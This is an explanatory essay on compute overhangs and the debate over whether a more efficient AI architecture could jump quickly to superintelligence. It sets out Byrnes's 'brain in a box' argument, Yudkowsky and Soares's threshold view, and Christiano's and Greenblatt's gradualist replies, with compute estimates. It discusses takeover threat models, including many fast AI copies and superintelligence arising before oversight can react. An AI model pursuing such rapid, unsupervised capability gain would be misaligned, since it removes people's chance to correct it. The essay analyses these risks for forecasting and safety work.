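# Sudden capability jumps when a more efficient AI architecture meets existing compute

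## What a compute overhang is and how a new architecture could use one

A compute overhang, also called a hardware overhang, is a stock of existing computer chips that new software could immediately use for far more capable artificial intelligence. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, contrasts this with software arriving while hardware is still expensive, in which case the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare. When there is an overhang, the arrival of one powerful system probably means there will be many of them.

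A new architecture, meaning a new design for the neural networks behind modern AI, is one kind of software that could make use of such a stock. Suppose someone found a design that needed a hundredth of the computation that current designs need. Whoever had it could get a hundred times as much work out of every chip now running the old design. Some researchers fear that AI could go from unimpressive to dangerous this way, with no stages in between.

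### Training, running and the measurement of gains

A neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Its architecture determines what those operations are and how they connect. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before that, most language models used recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which process text one word at a time.

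Training sets the model's parameters. The network predicts the next piece of a text, the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and this repeats over trillions of pieces. Training a large model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model means using those parameters to produce an answer, which takes a little computation each time someone asks a question.

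Compute is the amount of calculation in either activity, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The chips that do these calculations are called accelerators, and they are usually compared using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, the largest known training run was for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often don't publish exact figures, so there may well have been larger runs.

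More training compute lowers a model's error in a regular way, and a formula fitted to that regularity is a scaling law. A simple form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are fitted constants. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares old and new language-model designs by training small versions of each, uses curves of this kind with E set at 1.9. Returns diminish steeply. With α at 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, a hundred times more compute removes about a fifth of the removable error. Small differences in error can still go with large differences in what a model can do, which is one reason why forecasts from scaling laws to abilities are shaky.

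Architectures differ in these curves, and researchers express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the extra training compute that would improve performance as much as the innovation does, and applies it to techniques that developers add after training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the same measure to architectures, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given error has a gain of 2. In general, the gain is G if the old method needs G × C compute to reach the error that the new method reaches with C.

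The product G × C is called effective compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho illustrates it with a graph of capability against training compute, in which better software shifts the whole curve to the left. He adds that this picture is too simple, because the gain from an innovation can grow or shrink as training compute increases.

### From idle hardware to a busy fleet

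The idea of an overhang goes back at least to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which examined a popular argument that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. The argument assumed that chips as powerful as the brain would become cheap within decades and that the software would follow about twenty years later. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), focuses on the weakness of the second assumption. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable rise in machine intelligence. The scarce input may have been a series of insights, each of which depended on the one before.

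They argued that the pace of progress depends on whether hardware or software is the limit. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest computers can run it, leaving little computing power for a second copy. Progress after that can be no faster than growth in the supply of chips. If software is the limit, chips will keep improving for years after they are powerful enough, so when the missing insight comes, there will already be enough computing power to run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that the arrival of human-level AI will be both late and smooth.

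Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea in 2012. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, illustrated it with digital minds copied across the world's hardware until they outnumber people. In the same year, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* included overhangs in a general account of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because adding chips takes no new ideas. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

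In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asked why any hardware would sit unused, since cheap and useful hardware would surely be in use long before AI reached human level. Another suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike existing methods that it fails completely until it is finished, but admitted that someone would still have to explain why it would behave that way.

The objection was correct on one point, since AI developers did not leave chips idle while they waited for better ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Companies built this computing capacity for AI and use it for AI, although Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the developers of the most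 advanced models probably use less than half of it.

The 2010 sense of an overhang, hardware that sits unused until the right software exists, therefore describes the present poorly. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, offers a better definition, in which new algorithms come to exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Such an overhang can exist even when every chip is in use. Nobody can measure it in advance, because its size depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. Because the two senses cause confusion, *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding the term or reserving it for a measurable quantity, how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

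### Stronger models, more copies, more developers

The most direct way to use an overhang is to train one much stronger model. A developer trains the new architecture on the chips that would have trained the next model of the old kind, and gets a result that the old architecture would have needed G times the compute to reach. The developer may not need to build new data centers for this. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training run 23 times a month. The original run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 90 to 100 days.

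An overhang could also let very many copies of an AI run at once. The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that once training ends, the training hardware can run large numbers of AIs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running the model takes about two. Chips that spent three months training a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 30 trillion tokens in the next three months, enough for nearly 40,000 copies each writing 100 tokens a second continuously. The true number would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

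This abundance of copies follows every large training run, with or without a new architecture. A new architecture adds to it only if it is also more efficient to run, and one that is more efficient to train may not be. Conversely, multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that makes it more efficient to run, brought no gain in training according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

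A more efficient architecture might also let small groups train models that only the largest developers could train before. With a 100-fold gain, matching the performance of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the same Epoch AI article, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, that comes to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer with DeepSeek's resources at the time could almost have managed the more efficient run.

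Large developers would have the new method too, unless its inventors kept it secret. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) distinguishes an access effect, where more groups can train a model of a given performance, from a performance effect, where each group gets more from the compute it has. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) concludes that falling costs help large investors keep their lead even as others reproduce what the leaders could do earlier. A dangerous capability would then probably appear first at a large developer and spread after a delay that depends on the size of the efficiency gain and on who knows the method.

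### A hundredfold gain in years of ordinary progress

If a new architecture has an efficiency gain, G, of 100, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives the same result as a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the old architecture. One way to judge the size of this jump is by how long developers would have needed to make it without the new architecture. If effective compute would otherwise have grown g-fold a year, they would have needed ln G / ln g years, regardless of the size of the original run.

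Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 100-fold efficiency gain equals 2.9 years of compute growth. Algorithms are also improving, which shortens that time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of that improvement, all near 3- to 4-fold a year. Ho at Epoch AI guessed a higher rate that month, about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

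| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years of progress in a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| not counted | 5× | 2.9 |
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 10× | 2.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 1.7 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 50× | 1.2 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 250× | 0.8 |

These figures are rough. Ho suspects that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from better data, and some from the growth of compute itself. If compute growth does contribute, multiplying the two rates counts that contribution twice. Growth in compute may also slow. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes a factor of about 1.4 a year to lengthening training runs, and projects that this trend will reach its economic limit around 2027. Without that factor, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain would equal 3.6 years of compute growth.

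So a hundredfold gain brings forward roughly one to three years of progress, which is a lot compared with the gaps between leading developers. At 15-fold growth a year, the gain is worth 1.7 years, or about 24 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which has lately risen 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows the three leading models of September 2026 within four points of one another. A hundredfold gain is also larger than most estimates of the gain from the transformer, the standard example of an architectural breakthrough. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and Epoch AI gives 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Larger gains add years slowly because the formula is logarithmic, so even a 1,000-fold gain is worth only 2.6 years at the same growth rate.

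The jump is much larger when the new model is compared with its own predecessor instead of the best existing AI. Suppose the last version anyone had seen was a prototype trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP, and the developer then went straight to 5 × 10²⁶. The finished model would be 100-fold ahead of the best existing AI in effective compute, but at least 10,000-fold ahead of the prototype. The lead over existing AI affects how far the new system outpaces the defences and institutions built around existing AI, while the gap between prototype and finished model affects how much warning people get and whether a developer could cross it in one step.

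### Where the two sides part

People who fear a sudden jump think someone could find a far more efficient architecture and train it at full scale on chips already installed, before anyone had built a moderately capable version. Others expect gradual progress, arguing that new methods start out weak, need years of engineering before they work at scale, and improve step by step even when chips are plentiful.

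Much of the disagreement is about whether an architecture's gains grow with compute, whether improvements found in small experiments hold at larger scale, and how long earlier architectures took to reach the largest training runs. The two sides also disagree about what developers would have to rebuild around a new design and how fast chip owners could switch to it. They interpret the efficiency of the human brain differently, along with the sudden successes of AlphaGo at Go and AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein shapes. Finally, they disagree about whether AI systems that do research would compress years of engineering into months, and what outsiders would notice before the large training run began.

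## The case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed argument for a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that a small group will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, within two years. "Foom" is old slang for such a leap. Byrnes expects it to come from a new paradigm, an approach to building AI that includes the training method and data as well as the architecture.

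Byrnes argues that a fairly simple learning algorithm, unlike today's language models, remains to be found, and that it will need very little compute. He expects that once it does anything impressive, very little further research will be needed to reach superintelligence. He concludes that the transition will be short and may happen within a single training run. Byrnes uses the algorithm's simplicity to support his later claims, so anyone who doubts that it will be simple has reason to doubt those claims too.

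### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Byrnes points out that no language model can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Some people can do this, so some algorithm can too. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for it, and that neither more compute nor further training will change that.

His evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and these have produced only toy simulations. A correct and complete theory would yield a simulation that could see, talk and run companies, so neuroscientists must not have found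 one yet.

Byrnes believes the algorithm is fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and because little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. The same brain design later produced farming, science and rockets, none of which resembles life on the African savannah. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, to be just as flexible. A person piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, without a redesigned brain. If AGI learns this way, engineers won't have to adapt it separately to robotics, industrial design and every other field, a task that normally slows the spread of a technology.

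One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but he gives examples of simple ideas that people overlooked for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and he thinks a proof could still be elegant. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't show that one remains undiscovered in AI, where companies have spent billions of dollars looking. Byrnes considers his argument from the cortex stronger.

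The cortex shows that a different learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show whether language models could do so too. Byrnes has not made his full argument on that question public. He explained in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that his reasons, if correct, might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Outsiders therefore can't check one of the premises his forecast depends on most.

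### What Byrnes changed in 2026

The 2023 essay predicted that language models would "plateau" before they could transform the world. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision, have since become much better. In early 2026 Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked Byrnes whether this had surprised him. Byrnes said he had never held a strong view, but if forced to guess beforehand, he would have expected current models to be less powerful than they are. He also said "plateau" had never been the right word.

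In a note added to the essay in June 2026, he compares language models with chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but none of them will take over the world. Language models may likewise keep improving at some things but always remain bad at others, which he thinks are essential.

He kept his forecast of a different and more dangerous paradigm, which in 2025 he had put "probably 5 to 25 years" away. His new wording is harder to refute than the old, because anything a language model learns to do can be counted as something it was always going to be good at. His example of the billion-dollar company is still a fairly clear test. He also told Liron that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything in books, on the internet or in data that AI companies have commissioned.

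### Training on a handful of chips

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card will be enough to train human-level AI and to run it at human speed. He bases this largely on his view of what the brain computes. He also points out that LSTMs and transformers follow different curves of performance against compute, so a more unusual algorithm could follow a curve that nobody can predict from today's models. That is a good reason to distrust the present curves, but the new curve could also be worse, so only the comparison with the brain supports a figure as low as his.

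He also estimates that the new method would need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 25,000 times less than the largest known training run. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and to get from random settings to adult human ability in a couple of weeks.

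These figures agree only roughly. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, ten H100s would take about eight weeks to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP. Byrnes presents the numbers as guesses, and they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

If they are even roughly right, the overhang is enormous. The largest known data center, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could handle 150,000 of these training runs at once. Byrnes expects that when AGI arrives, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. He also expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He therefore thinks governments would benefit only a little from knowing where the giant data centers are and what they are running.

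### Why the method would look useless until it was nearly finished

Training that needs little compute would not by itself cause a jump, since researchers could still improve the system slowly and visibly over decades. Byrnes rules out such slow progress because he estimates that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and development separate the first impressive system from superintelligence. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence, as putting millions of person-years between the same two points.

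Byrnes starts counting only once a system is impressive, by which he means that it helps with AI research, opens up huge commercial opportunities or is at least visibly intelligent. Many years of difficult work may come before that point. He compares the method in those years to probabilistic programming today, a specialty that does well on a few benchmarks, has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, and otherwise attracts little interest. A new method also won't get much money or attention until it can do things that language models can't.

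Early versions would be so poor because they would not imitate people. A language model, by contrast, learns to continue human text, and even a mediocre imitator reproduces some of the knowledge in what it copies. Developers of language models therefore get useful products early and can improve them in steps, although Byrnes thinks existing human knowledge limits how far the models can improve.

People learn from one another differently than language models learn from text. Someone who hears a baffling remark will usually ask what it means, whereas a language model trained on the remark becomes more likely to produce it in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes says a language model trained on data without grammar would never do this.

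An algorithm that learns as people do would have to build its understanding from nothing, and it could do little until most of that work was done. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from scratch instead of copying human games. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and very little more to make it far better than any human.

He adds that every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also stop a system from using language and doing intellectual work that language models can't. A system that can do both has therefore already overcome those obstacles. He considers the remaining steps comparatively easy, such as adding more simulated neurons, running the system faster, and making copies and combining what they learn.

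The argument is weaker if developers can get useful results earlier by mixing imitation into the new method, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects. Byrnes thinks such a mixture would probably perform worse than ordinary language models, and certainly no better, so it would not be impressive in his sense.

### Two years or less, without self-improvement

Byrnes expects the new paradigm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years. At the low end, one training run produces both the first impressive system and the first superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. Nobody would have had a chance to study a weaker version, because the only weaker versions would be intermediate states of the same run.

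Slow training could prevent a sudden jump, since an AI that learned at a human pace would need decades. Byrnes assumes that an AI could learn at least 100 times faster than a person, partly because many copies could gather experience in parallel. A hundredfold speed-up would shorten twenty years of learning to about ten weeks, so his estimate of a couple of weeks requires a speed-up closer to 500-fold. He expects researchers to achieve most of the speed-up while the method is still obscure, because nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of programming could make it much shorter.

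The resulting AI would have gaps in its knowledge. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, but after a day of reading and experimenting it could understand the subject better than any human expert.

Many accounts of a fast takeoff, though not Byrnes's, depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, which then improve AI faster still. Bostrom's formula gives the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes steadily harder to improve, but automated researchers add more than enough effort to make up for it. In Byrnes's account, progress is just as fast with an ordinary number of human researchers, because the difficulty is low.

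He thinks self-improvement may well happen too, but would only slightly shorten an already short period. In his view, an AI that does excellent AI research would have a general competence it could apply to everything else, and by then the dangerous transition would be over.

Byrnes also expects that nobody will sell or widely use the new AI before it becomes superintelligent. The research would be cheap enough that developers wouldn't need product revenue to buy more chips, and engineers would gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's. The developers could choose to go slowly, but they would need a long lead and excellent secrecy, and he thinks going slowly would realistically gain months at best.

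### The search for a bottleneck

Byrnes considers an objection inspired by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has long argued for a gradual takeoff. The objection is that developers could use speed, scale and copying before AI reaches human level, not only after, to compensate for whatever the AI still lacked. AI would then become useful in stages.

Byrnes replies that if progress is gradual, something must be slowing it down, and he challenges gradualists to name it. This obstacle would have to let the new method do impressive things that are clearly on the way to AGI, but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. A gradualist can say of any single ingredient that it is easy to supply and that the delay comes from something else, but this can't be true of every ingredient. Byrnes can't think of any obstacle that fits.

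A very large number of small problems, each of which takes time to solve, could slow progress. Byrnes thinks there are unlikely to be so many if intelligence has a simple core. He also expects the neuroscience literature to help with any that do arise, because once researchers understand in outline how the brain learns, they can search some 100,000 existing papers for missing details.

Language models seem to be a counterexample, since their efficiency is often said to have come from many improvements over many years. Byrnes disputes this account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he cites in a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026. He argues that the account is misleading and that, where it is true, it reflects language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute. He expects the new paradigm not to depend on huge amounts of either.

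Byrnes can't name a bottleneck, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one. Nobody has built the method, and engineers often discover what will delay a project only after they have started it. The challenge is still useful because it forces gradualists to be specific.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, give a different argument for a sudden jump. In the online supplement, *If Anyone Builds It*, they respond to the idea that progress will stay gradual as long as the smartest AIs always use a large part of the world's computing power.

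One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence probably has thresholds, beyond which a small further improvement has very large effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual but fast by the standards of evolution, and the change from pre-industrial to industrial civilization was faster still. Other animals had no time to adapt to either in any meaningful way, so even continuous progress can be too fast for others to keep up.

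In their example, the first dangerous AI needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power just to run. It then discovers better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there are a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. To show how much room there is for such discoveries, they compare a modern data center, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human, who uses about 100 watts.

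Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need several of Byrnes's premises. The first system can be expensive and come from any paradigm, and people may have used its weaker predecessors for years. But they must assume that the AI does the decisive research itself, and quickly. The comparison of electricity use suggests that large gains are physically possible, but it doesn't show how long even a very capable AI would take to find them.

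### A basement or a large lab

Predictions of a sudden jump come in a stronger and a weaker form, which are easy to confuse. The stronger form is that a small group with a few chips could take AI from unimpressive to superintelligent, which Byrnes calls "brain in a box in a basement". The weaker form is that a large lab could use a new method to train a system on the clusters it already has and end up with something far beyond existing AI. The table shows which premises each prediction needs.

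| Premise | Basement | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| A much better method remains to be found | Needed | Needed |
| A few chips are enough for training | Needed | Not needed, if the run fits on existing clusters |
| Little work remains after the first impressive result | Needed, at most tens of person-years | Needed only in calendar time |
| No one trains and releases versions of intermediate strength | Needed | Needed |
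| No large lab gets there first | Needed | Not needed |
| AI systems improve themselves | Not needed | Not needed |

The amount of remaining work matters much more for a small team than for a large lab. At the top of Byrnes's range, 30 person-years, a team of five would need six years. Finishing within his two-year limit would take 15 people working full time, which is a small company rather than a lone inventor. A lab with 200 researchers on the problem could do 400 person-years of work in those two years, if they could divide it up efficiently. The large-lab prediction can therefore be correct even if Byrnes has underestimated the work more than tenfold.

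The basement prediction is also weak because large labs can read the same papers. If an algorithm can reach superintelligence on ten chips, a cruder version might get there earlier on 100,000. A small group would get there first only if the labs ignored the method, or if the crude version failed no matter how many chips it used. Byrnes's claim that the method looks useless until it is nearly finished therefore has to be true of very large training runs too.

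In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt gave rough probabilities for events close to each prediction. He put about 3% on a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He put about 10% on new algorithms causing a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, perhaps 400-fold in effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. The second event is much less extreme, so the gap between the estimates reflects the size of the jump as well as the size of the developer.

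The large-lab prediction also requires the new method to run well on chips that companies bought for language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the history of AI as a family tree that runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning to the transformer and today's chatbots. It suggests that AGI will very likely share neural networks with language models, and probably deep learning as well. A method that close to current ones could probably use the same chips with modest changes.

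Byrnes expects an architecture less closely related to today's artificial neural networks. He notes that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the sense that artificial ones are, though experts disagree about whether this matters. He still doesn't expect hardware to cause much delay, because researchers are already trying to make small brain-inspired models run efficiently on ordinary chips.

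## The case for gradual arrival

People who expect gradual progress can accept much of what Byrnes believes, including that a far better learning algorithm may exist and that the chips already installed may be able to run it. But they reject the idea that the algorithm's first working version will be nearly as good as its last. Paul Christiano made the general argument in 2018, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research applied it to Byrnes's forecast in 2025.

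### A worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions of a thing are easier to build. He also claims that the slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. If both claims are true, weaker systems will have transformed the economy before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length.

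Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output growing 3 or 4% a year doubles roughly every twenty years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so what this debate calls a "slow takeoff" is still extremely fast.

He expects people to build the intermediate versions because they would be very profitable. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that would still transform it. The earlier investor would earn six months of enormous profits.

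Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He says he would find the case for a fast takeoff fairly persuasive if it were nearly as strong as the case for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons. He thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains but very different achievements. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or the ability to do science, so these could change abruptly while the traits under selection changed smoothly. AI developers aim directly for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily.

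He gives a similar answer to the idea that AI will cross a threshold of generality. If generality is very valuable, designers will accept high cost and low speed to get it early. By the same reasoning, an architecture with some crucial new property would first appear in a slow and expensive form.

### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky accepts that a worse version always comes first, but he doubts that it comes early enough, or does enough, to matter. The first nuclear reactor went from almost sustaining a chain reaction to sustaining one in about an hour. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, but grows if the average is 1.001. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. When comparing chimpanzees with humans, he thinks it matters little what evolution was selecting for. Humans show that a small design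 change can greatly increase ability, and AI developers could come across such a change.

Christiano replied that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, just as culture overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast. If some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have reached superintelligence first. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

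Yudkowsky compared the dangerous AI to a system that only starts working once somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes deep neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he doesn't expect it to happen to the best systems in the field, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. A newer system that improves faster could still overtake them, but he bets that people will start using it while it is slightly worse than what it replaces. The size of the jump from a new architecture therefore depends partly on whether anyone trains a large model with it around the time it catches up with the old one, or only once it is far ahead.

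Yudkowsky asked whether transformers had made the graphs of AI progress jump. Christiano, who had only one graph in mind, said they had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with larger models and other changes in architecture. He added that transformers came before people began testing the tasks they help with most. Yudkowsky said the first dangerous method might begin the same way, with no big jump on existing tests but much faster improvement on tasks few people cared about. So a smooth graph for the transformer isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

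Afterwards Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was assuming a world without secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel defines as facts that people could discover but few yet know. In such a world, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before someone else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers and the builders of the first reactor worked at the edges of large fields, where total spending was high but few others were trying the same thing.

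Existing chips are a serious problem for Christiano's argument. He conceded that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if investment in AI research jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. A similar jump is possible for a single architecture, because a company could move it from a few dozen chips to a giant cluster without any sudden change in the industry's total spending.

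Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to agree on a bet. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would be replaced by slightly better ones, and that these tools would speed up programming considerably before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. Coding tools have improved over many releases since then, which fits Christiano's prediction but doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's view.

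Greenblatt sees the growth of AI investment as some evidence for gradual arrival. Gradualists predicted that weaker AI would attract massive investment, and it has, whereas people who expected a sudden jump made almost no prediction about it. He thinks this should roughly double the odds of gradual arrival. Someone who was 90% confident of a sudden jump would then be 82% confident, so the evidence matters mainly to people who were undecided.

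### Efficiency as the bottleneck

Greenblatt responds to Byrnes's challenge to name a bottleneck by pointing to inefficiency. He expects that, to match top experts, an early version of the architecture would need something like 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime, although it would already be better than people at a number of specific tasks. Researchers would then need time to make it as efficient as the brain. He considers it possible but unlikely that the neuroscience literature would make this quick.

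At 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, a 1,000-fold improvement would take 6.3 years, and at 10-fold a year it would take three. A new method might improve faster than that, since Christiano himself says things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. Developers with large clusters also wouldn't have to wait for the method to become as efficient as the brain.

For that reason, Greenblatt expects the method to work first at very large scale. If the finished method needed 2 × 10²² FLOP, as Byrnes estimates, a version 1,000 times less efficient would need 2 × 10²⁵, about as much as GPT-4's training run. Large developers can already do training runs of that size. Greenblatt predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

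This argument for gradual arrival applies more to a small team than to a large lab. Greenblatt says an inefficient method would be limited either by how fast its developers can scale up their compute or by how fast the world can make more chips. He notes that scaling up is fairly quick if the data centers built for language models are available. A lab that owned one could avoid much of the delay.

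Byrnes could also reply that researchers will make most of the efficiency gains while the method is still obscure. The two forecasts therefore depend on whether a developer would pay for a very large training run with a method that had not yet beaten language models. If one would, a crude version will appear early and in public view. Otherwise, the method may become much more efficient before anyone tries it at full scale.

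Greenblatt also disputes that an algorithm would be quick to develop just because it is simple. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research and development. He thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model, while Byrnes thinks people overstate the brain's complexity. Greenblatt replied that even the parts of the brain that learn from scratch are probably much more complex than a language model's learning algorithm, and would work far worse if engineers simplified them to that level.

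Language models are weaker evidence for gradual arrival than they seem. Their progress took years, but it is unclear how much of that time went into refining the algorithm and how much into getting more chips and data. When Byrnes asked what had made the models more efficient since 2019, Greenblatt said that much of the answer was proprietary and that nobody had a good understanding of the improvements made after GPT-3 (2020).

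### Combining the new method with language models

Greenblatt expects developers to use early versions of a new method together with language models. The combination would continue the existing trend, perhaps faster, rather than start from nothing. He argues that almost any approach allows a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Human brains don't imitate as much as language models do, but he thinks a brain-like algorithm would probably do better if engineers modified it and spent 10²⁶ FLOP training it to imitate the best human data.

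Byrnes answered that if someone's brain had a module that made her repeat whatever she had heard in the same situation, the module would hinder her understanding. Knowing what other people would say would help her, but he calls that prediction, not imitation.

Greenblatt doesn't think language models just repeat things in this way. Training on random code makes them better in many other contexts, and he thinks people learn similarly from what they are exposed to, though they remember much less. It doesn't matter to him whether this is called imitation or prediction, as long as human data makes progress through the human range more continuous. Both men agree that a system can gain from predicting people, but they disagree about whether a brain-like algorithm could gain enough from human text while it was still weak. Nobody can test this without having the algorithm.

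Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that it implies language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and a new method with vast computing resources would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, which is quite unlike a brain in a basement.

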